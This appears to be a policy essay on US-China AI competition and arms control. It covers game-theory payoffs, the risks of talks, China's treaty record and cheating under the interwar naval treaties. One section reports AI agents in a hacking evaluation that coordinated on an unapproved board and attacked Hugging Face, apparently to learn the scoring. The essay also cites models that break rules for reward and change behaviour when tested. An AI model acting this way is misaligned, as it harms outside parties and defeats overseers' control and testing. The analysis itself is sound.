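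The best argument on the other side is still recursive self-improvement, which could turn a lead of a few months into one of 15 steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make losing control of the AI more likely. But that added risk doesn't help a country whose rival does keep control, so the possibility of lasting dominance is still a good reason to value winning highly, though not to treat such dominance as certain.

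### How likely is a catastrophe?

Nobody has measured the risk from racing, so modellers rely on surveys of experts. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. They also cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome roughly as bad as extinction. They use 15 per cent in their own model because that figure also covers catastrophes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of control.

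These figures don't clearly support either side. With the illustration's original scores, a 15 per cent risk from racing alone is well below the 30 per cent threshold, so an official who accepted that estimate would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If winning scored 80 and losing 40, the same estimate would mean a stag hunt. The surveys also asked about AI in general, not about the risk when one country races and the other holds back. That risk could be lower, since a country with no close rival has less reason to hurry.

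An incident in July 2026 provides a different kind of evidence. From 11 to 13 July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the incident that August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

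This is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of AI systems it believes it has contained and take a week to notice. It is weaker evidence that AI will try to take power. METR thought the agents' actions were mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring worked. The exercise was also about hacking, which makes their hacking less surprising, and people did stop them.

To raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 30 per cent, an official would need evidence almost four times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Such an incident might be that strong if the official had assumed that containment worked, but it might barely matter if they already expected accidents like this on the way to safe AI. An optimist could even argue that small public failures help, because companies then repair what went wrong.

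Later evidence makes the optimist's argument harder to sustain. Rendall and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report on a security incident, along with the reports on Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Citing OpenAI's safety document for its Astra model, they add that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A repair may therefore pass the next test without having worked. The 2026 evidence points to a higher risk, but nobody can say whether the risk is high enough to change which game the two countries are playing.

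### If Washington and Beijing disagree about the risk

Now suppose the governments disagree about the risks, with Washington estimating them at 10 and 20 per cent and Beijing at 40 and 50. Washington is then in a prisoner's dilemma and races. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, but it knows that Washington will race, so it races too and expects to get 30 instead of 12. A low estimate by either government is enough to start the race, so Americans who fear AI can't rely on their own government's caution if Beijing thinks the risks are low.

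Although restraint based on trust has failed, an enforceable agreement could still work because both governments prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Washington values mutual restraint at 70 and a mutual race at 48, while Beijing values them at 70 and 30.

The two governments may not know each other's estimates either. A Chinese leader who privately feared AI would need to be 64 per cent sure that Washington would hold back, and so would first have to guess what Washington believes. Public statements help little, because governments can misrepresent their fears as easily as their strength. Slowing down first would be more convincing, but a government in a stag hunt is afraid to do that.

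Shared evidence may help more, because American and Chinese officials who studied the same incident reports might move closer together in their estimates. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 could be useful for this, although they set it up for warnings. Shared evidence would help less if the officials agreed on the facts but still drew opposite conclusions. Roussel and colleagues leave for future work the case where the two sides disagree about how harmful a catastrophe would be, which is a considerable gap in a model meant to explain what rival governments will do.

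### When the hawks are right

A hawk who thinks the risk is low can favour racing without misunderstanding game theory. If racing alone has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, it is worth 95 in the illustration, while mutual restraint is worth 70. Either country would then gain by racing while the other held back, so neither should trust a bare promise unless each can punish the other later. The claim that racing is irrational assumes a level of danger that this hawk disputes.

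A hawk can also take the danger seriously and still favour racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of its advantage for safety at the critical moment. A country with a rival just behind it would risk losing its lead if it stopped to check its work. On this view, a close race might have a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and a race with a comfortable lead only a 10 per cent chance. Those figures give the payoffs of 90, 70, 30 and 18 mentioned earlier, which form a prisoner's dilemma even though the hawk agrees with every warning about close races.

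Armstrong and colleagues provide some support for this. In their model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so doubling the lead doubles the precautions until safety is complete. Hawks add that researchers may need the most advanced models to learn how to control them, in which case stopping development would also hold back safety work.

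Even Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which building is the rational choice for a state that puts its own survival first. In their example, the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers no better than losing control. It therefore builds, because that is the smaller risk. They use the case to show that a danger to all humanity may not stop a state that fears its rival more. They think the solution is an agreement that makes China unlikely to build.

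Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a great deal to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then accept Washington's preferred safety rules. The American government would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. These are strong objections to the plan and reasons to raise the 10 per cent, but they don't refute the hawk's reasoning. A hawk who raised the figure above 30 would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

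A prisoner's dilemma justifies refusing to hold back on trust, but not refusing a deal that inspectors could enforce, because both players still prefer mutual restraint, worth 70, to a race, worth 48. A hawk who would reject even a perfectly verified limit must believe that the United States is in a deadlock. That could be true if the United States were confident enough of winning. With an 80 per cent chance of victory, a race that ended without catastrophe would be worth 84 to it. A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe lowers that to about 76, still enough to justify turning the deal down, but a 20 per cent risk lowers it to about 67, so the United States should sign.

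## Would China use AI talks to buy time?

A hawk who would accept a verified limit still needs a Chinese government that is willing to negotiate one. Chris McGuire doubts that there is one at present. He led US–China AI policy under Joe Biden, and had earlier been the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argued that the Chinese government sees talks on AI safety as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. His argument goes roughly like this:

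1. At the Geneva talks in 2024, Washington sent leading technical experts to discuss shared dangers. Beijing sent diplomats who complained about US export controls on AI chips.

2. This is how Chinese strategists think about arms control in general. Leading military writers call it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to Soviet decline.

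3. Beijing would treat a limit on AI as arms control. As long as it thinks it can catch up, and doesn't fear punishment for cheating, it won't accept any limit that would keep it behind.

4. The United States should therefore widen its lead first, by closing the loopholes in its chip controls. A China that was far behind and afraid of American AI would want limits, and would be more likely to keep them because it would fear getting caught.

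McGuire considers two alternatives. Washington could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up and hope that it then behaves well. Or it could wait for an AI disaster to push the two countries toward agreement, as the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed the Americans and the Soviets, who signed their first agreements nine months later. He thinks Washington would be gambling on China's goodwill in the first case and on a catastrophe in the second.

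He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually take cooperation. For now, he wants a dialogue that covers safety but leaves out chips, so citing him against all talks overstates his position.

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks China might enter negotiations if it believed it could use them to hamper American progress. He writes that in talks on conventional weapons, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. He gives no example, so the claim is hard to check, but the same tactic could work with AI. Suppose the largest American training runs used 10²⁷ operations and the largest Chinese ones 10²⁶. A ceiling of 3 × 10²⁶ would stop American developers from repeating their largest runs, while Chinese developers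 could still triple the size of theirs.

American negotiators could make the same calculation and reject the proposed threshold. The greater danger is a threshold that looks fair when both sides sign it but comes to favor one of them as methods change. Lewis thinks people don't yet understand AI well enough to write thresholds that last.

### Who went to Geneva

The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed in California to bring their experts together. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended recall that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's team, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that his counterparts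 were professional and courteous, but he thinks they sought geopolitical advantage.

So McGuire is probably right about what the Chinese officials discussed, but less clearly right about who they were. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists officials from China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator, alongside the diplomats. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Neither list shows who was an engineer.

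However, the diplomats were in charge. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports that a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America co-chaired the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out that the agencies that usually handle technical AI governance did not lead. Asia Society blames the channel's collapse mainly on generalist staffing, and counts the US National Security Council among the generalists.

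The Americans brought a grievance too, China's misuse of AI, though they never specified in public what they meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). US officials had told journalists beforehand that they expected no concrete agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the two governments expected to have different conversations, which seems fairer than saying that one side was serious and the other was not. If Chinese officials believed that Washington was using safety to hold China back, they would naturally bring up the chip controls.

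Geneva was also a single meeting, so nobody learned how Chinese officials would have behaved in a second or third round. Six months later, Biden and Xi issued their statement on nuclear weapons, which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called "a breaking of the seal". Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found little interest.

### Four promises

McGuire also says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but he doesn't name the ones it broke. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics accuse Beijing of a long history of deception on arms control and military communication. Four promises are especially relevant, and they support different conclusions.

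In September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The security firm FireEye reported the following June that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the decline began in 2014, before the promise. In late 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The US Justice Department then charged two men it linked to China's intelligence service with a long campaign of commercial hacking, which Beijing denied. People still disagree about whether China complied for a while or merely moved the hacking from its army to better-hidden civilians. By 2018 the two countries were also in a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping the promise.

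On the same visit, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it was building on reefs. China later installed military runways, radar and, according to US officials, anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles. American officials regard this as a broken promise. Chinese officials reply that the equipment is defensive, that the islands are Chinese territory, and that US naval patrols made it necessary. Xi stated an intention but signed nothing, so there was no agreed definition of militarisation. Still, an American negotiator would be foolish to accept a Chinese statement of intent about AI after this.

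Nuclear testing is the clearest case of China buying time. China rejected the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests, and exploded its first bomb a year later. In 1994 it joined negotiations on a complete ban and kept testing while they continued. It stopped in July 1996, announced a moratorium, and signed the treaty two months later. The current dispute is about very small explosions. In February 2026, the US government accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020, which Beijing denied. The organisation that monitors the ban said its instruments had recorded two small seismic events that day, too weak for it to determine the cause. China therefore used the talks to finish its testing programme, but the talks also produced a limit that it has either kept or broken only in ways that are hard to detect.

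The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the narrowest of the four. It covers only the decision to use them, so either military could still let AI track incoming missiles or recommend targets. There is no public evidence that China has broken this promise, but nobody inspects for violations, so we can't conclude much about compliance. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field where the two countries would willingly give up AI's advantages. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen would be evidence against his view if Beijing confirmed it.

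None of this supports taking China's word. The two promises from 2015, which had vague terms or no inspectors, were the weakest. The test ban, which has a worldwide network of monitoring stations, has held up better. But four cases are too few to prove that monitoring made the difference, and stopping large tests may have suited China anyway once it had finished its own tests.

Chinese officials could draw up their own list. The United States signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it (nor has China). In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, which China had helped to negotiate, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

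China could also break an AI agreement that its leaders meant to keep. During an anti-pollution campaign that began in 2013, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect local industry. That changed when Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed the local officials. A city that depends on an AI company for growth and prestige would have a similar reason to help it hide a training run, and Washington would find it hard to tell whether the city or Beijing was responsible.

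### What Beijing objects to

Beijing's reply to Dario Amodei in September 2026 stopped short of rejecting any slowdown at all, although it sounded like it did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), the Foreign Ministry spokesman also said all parties should work together on AI, and he didn't mention a shared limit in his reported remarks. The Global Times complained in its editorial about "containment provisions targeting China".

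Chinese officials had been making this complaint for months. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, notes that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. In a July speech, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and opposed "overstretching the national security concept". China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to Washington's November rule on remote access to chips (Global Times, 2026).

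Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes Beijing's difficulty by asking what cooperation on frontier AI safety would consist of if the United States also restricts China's access to the chips needed to build frontier AI. It could consist of sharing accident warnings and methods for testing models, neither of which requires Chinese developers to have better chips. But these would not limit development, and it is harder to see why Beijing would accept a limit while the chip controls stayed in place.

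Some of this suspicion is useful to Beijing. A government that wanted to avoid limits for selfish reasons would also complain of containment, so we can't tell from the complaint alone what Beijing would do if Washington offered equal terms. Center thinks Chinese leaders may see American calls for a slowdown as a chance for Chinese companies to sell their models around the world while the United States agonises over safety.

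But Center also describes changes since 2024. More Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, the leadership talks about them more openly, and China is more confident because it has several capable models of its own. In September the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. A Chinese standards committee's list of AI dangers now includes models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. In Geneva, Chinese officials had reportedly dismissed this kind of worry as theoretical.

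But Chinese officials have been slower to make companies act on the danger than to recognise it. The committee's document is only guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and don't give outside evaluators a continuing role in a laboratory during training. Thorbecke also cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year.

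### Superintelligence or applications?

Whether China would use talks to buy time depends partly on what it wants the time for. The best public guide is its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which is mainly about using AI across the economy, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The previous plan treated AI mostly as a field of frontier research. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that Beijing is prioritising broad use of practical applications. A separate government policy, AI Plus, sets targets of 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 for AI devices, agents and applications, as MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* reports.

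The plan also mentions "exploring pathways towards AGI development", a phrase absent from earlier Chinese blueprints. This shouldn't be read as announcing a race, because the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", without the connotations of the English phrase, and "exploring pathways" sets no date. But people can no longer cite the absence of AGI from China's official plans as evidence that it isn't racing.

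Other evidence also supports the hawks. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the plan's pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help make China a global leader in AI and other technologies. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan prioritises what the Chinese military calls "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems. A country can seek military and commercial leadership in AI without trying to build superintelligence, but these aims would still make it reluctant to accept a broad limit on AI.

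China's behaviour abroad fits the emphasis on applications. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives promoted free Chinese models to ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* compares this to the spread of cheap Chinese solar panels and electric cars. Buying time would help this strategy too, because each year that American companies held back would give Chinese models longer to become the standard elsewhere.

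On balance, the public evidence suggests that Beijing's main priority is spreading AI applications. It is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do with more chips, because a country short of computing power has good reason to concentrate on applications whether or not it wants to build superintelligence. If the shortage ended, its priorities might change.

### Refusing to sign, or signing to catch up

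The critics' two predictions, that China will never sign and that it will gladly sign to catch up, can't both be true of the same deal. Each is plausible for some deals, depending on whether the terms freeze training, chip supply, or research.

| What the deal freezes | What China could still do | Its likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a ceiling that only American developers have reached | Train up to the ceiling, make more chips, improve its methods | Sign gladly |
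| Training only, with each country staying at its present level | Make more chips, improve its methods | Sign if it would use the time better than the United States |
| Training and chip supply | Improve its methods, spread applications | Refuse while it is short of chips |
| Training, chip supply and research | Spread applications | Refuse, unless it fears the technology more than second place |

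A freeze that covers only training could help China if China's computing power grows faster than America's while it lasts. Suppose American developers have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and both stocks double every year. After three years the ratio is still ten to one, so China has gained nothing from the freeze. Now suppose American companies invest less because they can't train bigger models, and their stock doubles only every two years. Over three years it grows by a factor of 2.8 while China's grows by a factor of 8, and the ratio falls to about 3.5 to one. China then ends the freeze in a much better position without having broken any rule.

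Buying time would work for China only if a pause slowed the United States more, which could easily happen. American companies build data centres to make money, whereas the Chinese government has made self-reliance in chips a national goal and might keep paying for factories through a pause. But American companies would also have a reason to keep building if they could still sell today's AI to millions of customers.

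Freezing chip supply as well would prevent this, so Beijing would probably refuse. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. A freeze near that ratio would end the self-reliance programme while China is still far behind. A freeze on research would also hurt China, because its developers rely on better methods to make up for their lack of chips, and the five-year plan names more efficient training as a priority. Research is also the easiest activity to hide, so if China did sign such a deal, critics would have reason to worry about cheating.

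McGuire's own view is consistent, since he thinks China is eager to talk and unwilling to sign an agreement. But talks alone don't stop anyone from training a model, so he needs to explain how else they would help China catch up.

Talks could most obviously buy China time by weakening US controls on chip exports. Chinese officials could offer safety promises in return for looser controls, or Washington could delay new ones to keep the talks going. The Carnegie Endowment says that the United States rejected "chips for safety" in 2024 and should do so again. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want talks, but would exclude export controls and access to American models from them. Thorbecke also opposes trading chip access for safety promises. So several people who favour dialogue agree with McGuire in opposing looser chip controls,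 the concession that would matter most.

The United States tightened the chip rules in November, three days before Trump met Xi, which is modest evidence that it can hold talks without making concessions to get them. The exemption for Nvidia's H200 chips may have been a concession in trade talks, and if so, it is evidence to the contrary.

China could also gain from technical discussions. If the two governments exchange methods for testing models, as Bessent expects, Chinese developers might learn something from the American methods. They would learn much less about how to build a better model, unless American officials were careless about what they shared.

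### Would a longer lead bring Beijing round?

McGuire's remedy, tighter controls, is harder to defend than his diagnosis. He thinks they could more than double the American lead, and that a frightened China would then welcome even modest limits on American AI. Events in the spring of 2026 give some support to this view. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, had prompted the two governments to explore an emergency channel. An American advance apparently helped persuade Beijing to talk, though only about a means of communication.

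China's history with nuclear weapons suggests a different pattern. In 1963, when it had no bomb, it refused a test ban that would have made it harder to get one. It accepted a ban in 1996, after it had built an arsenal and finished its tests. A long American lead in AI could lead China to refuse limits again. The comparison is imperfect because a fairly small nuclear arsenal can deter an attack, so China could safely stop testing, while a government may never feel that its AI is capable enough. Still, Center's observation that capable models have given China confidence also suggests that Beijing may be more willing to talk seriously when it feels less far behind.

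McGuire says that any agreement on AI safety today would be impossible to verify, but he expects China to comply later because it would fear that superior American models would catch it cheating. His plan therefore depends on AI making cheating much easier to detect. It might, but he offers no evidence that it will, and better AI could also help a cheater hide.

Controls might preserve the US lead without making China more willing to accept limits. In that case, McGuire's policy would leave Washington in a longer race that still ends without an agreement. None of this means that the United States should loosen its controls.

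### What Washington learns from talking

Former US officials who worked on China also answer the buying-time argument by saying that talks give the United States intelligence. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, made this case at an Asia Society event in July 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports her view that Americans need to keep talking to see where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. Without talks, she argued, they would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

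Hawks can support dialogue even if they doubt Beijing's sincerity, because the United States can learn from the talks. Even in Geneva, American officials learned that their counterparts cared much more about chips than about runaway AI. But Chinese officials learn from the same meetings, and a former American official has spoken publicly of exploiting vulnerabilities, which gives the Chinese side good reason to say little.

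How much Washington learns also depends on who attends. Many Chinese companies publish their models, so American engineers can study these without a meeting. But they can't learn from the models what Chinese officials fear, or how those officials would respond if a model escaped a company's control. Washington would need to hear that from the people in Beijing who would handle the emergency. McGuire's reading of Geneva will look dated if China sends such people to the next rounds and they discuss the dangers in detail, but much stronger if diplomats use the time to complain about chips again.

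## What do the interwar naval treaties show about cheating and withdrawal?

*AI Dialogue with China*, a May 2026 paper from the free-market R Street Institute, advises Washington that talks with China can be useful but that it should not sign any agreement. The paper bases this advice on two precedents. Japan openly left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and then built warships without treaty limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built an enormous weapons programme. R Street argues that both agreements failed because compliance was hard to verify and the penalties for breaking them were small, so they put the side that complied at a disadvantage.

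The naval case is easier to test than the Soviet case, because historians have the treaty texts, the ships' weights and records of what Japanese admirals thought they were gaining.

### What the navies signed

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were entering a battleship race that none of them wanted to pay for. President Warren Harding invited the other two to Washington, along with France and Italy. His Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by opening with a list of ships to scrap or cancel. Under the resulting treaty, the three main powers gave up 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023).

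The text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these totals:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan's allowance was 60 per cent of the American one. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody would start one for ten years. Cruisers could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but each country could build as many as it liked. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii.

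The 1922 treaty made no provision for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it started a new battleship or carrier, and give the ship's planned weight and main dimensions. Weight meant "standard displacement", the weight of the ship ready for war but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. This definition stopped each navy from choosing whichever method suited it, but the others still had to trust its figures. The treaty didn't require this much reporting for cruisers.

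A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the smaller ships too. It gave Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. It also extended the break in battleship building to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, according to a treaty record published by the UK Parliament. The notice took effect on 31 December 1936, when the London treaty also expired.

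### Ships heavier than their papers

Several signatories built ships heavier than they had promised. All weights below are approximate standard displacements, the measure the treaties used.

| Ship | Limit or declared weight (tons) | Actual weight (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myōkō-class cruisers, Japan | 10,000 | 11,600 | 16% |
| Mogami-class cruisers, Japan | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |
| Cruiser *Gorizia*, Italy | 10,000 | 11,700 | 17% |
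| Battleship *Bismarck*, Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| Carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, US | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |

The Mogami-class cruisers are the worst case. Japan lied about their weight. According to Navypedia, an online encyclopaedia of warships, the design had already reached 9,500 tons in 1931, a thousand more than Japan declared. The designers also planned, without breaking any rule, for a quick change of turrets from the 6.1-inch guns of a light cruiser to the 8-inch guns of a heavy one. Japan made the change from 1939, when no treaty forbade it.

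Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy, writes that such understatements did not increase the number of ships Japan could have. That is doubtful for the Mogami class, because the London treaty limited total tonnage. Japan counted the four ships as 8,500 tons each, or 34,000 tons of its allowance, but they actually came to about 44,000, so it hid roughly the weight of one more cruiser. But Hoffman is probably right that the cheating made little difference in the war. He credits Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons. The extra weight also made the Mogami cruisers unstable, and Japan had to widen their hulls.

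Foreign navies noticed that Japan was understating the weight of its Mogami-class cruisers. In 1935 the Royal Navy's head of ship design said of the declared figure that the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying". By October 1942, a recognition sheet from the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence (1942) listed the class's official weight as 8,500 tons and its estimated weight as 14,000. The official weight was false, though the American estimate was probably too high.

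Britain learned by accident that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* exceeded the treaty limit. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives her standard displacement as 11,683 tons, about 1,700 tons over. In August 1936 an aviation fuel explosion damaged her bow off Spain, and she had to put in for repairs at Gibraltar, a British base, where dockyard workers could see that she was far too heavy. They told their superiors, but the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Rome, according to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. Britain was already at odds with Italy over its invasion of Ethiopia, so Eden presumably saw little point in another quarrel.

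*Bismarck* came under a separate agreement of 1935, in which Britain allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of its own, with the same limit of 35,000 tons for each battleship. Germany began building *Bismarck* the next year, and the ship weighed nearly 41,700 tons, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. (The 50,900 tons given in World History Encyclopedia's *Battleship Bismarck* is the loaded weight, so it can't be compared with the limit.) At least one person on the British side suspected cheating, judging by the title of Maiolo's *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (1996), an article on the Admiralty's technical intelligence about the German navy.

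The American carriers are a less clear case of cheating. Hoffman counts them as 3,000 tons over the limit, but the treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt existing ships. American lawyers could argue that this allowance covered the excess.

Even without inspectors, British officials suspected or discovered cheating by all three of Britain's future enemies, Germany, Italy and Japan. Detection was imperfect, but the bigger weakness was that nobody had decided beforehand how to respond to violations too small to justify a crisis.

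### What Japan gained by leaving

Under the naval treaty's exit clause, one country's notice of withdrawal ended the agreement for everyone, so the United States was as free as Japan to build from the beginning of 1937. Japan started designing its giant battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* in 1934, but laid the first keel in 1937, after the limits had expired. These dates don't fit R Street's account, which says Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction while the other signatories remained constrained.

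The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker successor treaty in 1936 (Somogyi and Blanton 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). It limited the size of ships, but its "escalator" clauses let a signatory exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so (the blog Naval Gazing, 2019). The treaty therefore dealt with open withdrawal fairly well, since it did not oblige the United States to keep to the limits while Japan exceeded them.

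Leaving the treaties did give Japan more secrecy, because it no longer had to report on its battleships. In December 1939 the newspaper article *Pacific Naval Power* reported that Japan was building three battleships of 40,000 tons. *Yamato* displaced about 70,000 tons on her trials. Fuel explains only part of the gap. *Bismarck* was about 22 per cent heavier loaded than at standard displacement, which excludes fuel, and the same increase would bring a 40,000-ton ship to only about 49,000 tons.

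The secret ships were not worth what Japan gave up to build them. According to Weapons and Warfare, they used so much material that Japan built no destroyer escorts between 1941 and 1943, while American yards built over three hundred. Japan badly needed escorts to protect its merchant ships from submarines. When Tokyo announced a plan to equal the world's strongest navy within six years, Time commented that countries that start a naval race ahead tend to stay ahead.

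The United States was slow to respond to Japan's notice of withdrawal, though. Maurer and Maurer write that Franklin Roosevelt at first tried to tempt Japan back into negotiations by restraining American shipbuilding, which confirmed the Japanese militarists' belief that he wouldn't compete. Congress first voted to exceed treaty strength in May 1938, nearly three and a half years after Japan's notice. American industry then caught up quickly, and by 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan.

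In September 1941, a Japanese government document warned that the US Navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. Japan attacked that December. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, quotes the document as evidence that the treaties had helped create a temporary opportunity for attack. The case also closely matches Fearon's model of preventive war, in which a declining state fights because it expects worse terms later.

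Withdrawing from the naval treaties favoured Japan for about five years and then ruined it. Maurer and Maurer call Japan's naval build-up self-defeating, which is a reasonable verdict on its policy. But that offers little reassurance to anyone designing a treaty, because a temporary advantage was enough to encourage Japan to attack.

### Who kept the American fleet small?

R Street's argument also depends on the treaty having constrained the United States, and one count of warships seems at first to support this. In *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, Walsh (1944), who chaired the Senate's naval committee, cites the number of warships, excluding small river gunboats, that each country started or funded between the Washington conference and January 1929. Japan had 125, France 119, Italy 82, Britain 74 and the United States 11.

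But most of these ships were of types that the treaty left unlimited in number, so the United States could have built more of them too. It also did not build up to the treaty's limits on other types. In 1936 it was more than 50,000 tons below its limit for aircraft carriers, while Japan had used 79,000 of its 81,000 tons. Herbert Hoover asked Congress for no new ships during his four years as president. Even the plans of 1936 would not have brought the navy up to treaty strength until 1942, as Michael Krepon notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

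Walsh thought the treaty had "lulled" Americans into believing that they could lead the world to disarmament by example. Costlow similarly argues that Congress didn't want to pay for ships that the next treaty might abolish, and that British admirals found it hard to ask for carriers while politicians were hoping for further cuts. If Walsh and Costlow are right, the critics still have a case, because a treaty can weaken the side that keeps it by more than its terms require.

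Hoffman replies that Congress was already cutting the navy before the conference. It rejected Woodrow Wilson's 1919 expansion programme, slowed the building it had approved in 1916, and cut funding for sailors so far that the navy could not properly crew its existing ships. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume there would be no major war for ten years. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930, also blamed "Congress and the President, supported by the public" rather than the treaty he had negotiated. He had an obvious interest in defending the treaty, but Congress's votes support his account.

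Costlow's own first lesson, that arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made, weakens his position. If so, the treaties can't have been the main reason the United States and Britain built so little, though they may have prolonged an existing reluctance. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, supports this milder claim. It finds that the American public had become so attached to naval reduction that Roosevelt could not threaten Japan with a new arms race in 1935 and 1936, when such a threat might have kept Japan in the treaty.

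### Sixty per cent, or an open race

Japanese strategists wanted their fleet to have 70 per cent of the American tonnage because they assumed that an attacking fleet needed at least one and a half times the defender's strength. At 70 per cent, the Americans would have 1.43 times Japan's strength, just below that threshold, but at 60 per cent they would have 1.67 times. This is why one senior officer, Katō Kanji, wept when Japan accepted 60 per cent and swore that the war with America started that day.

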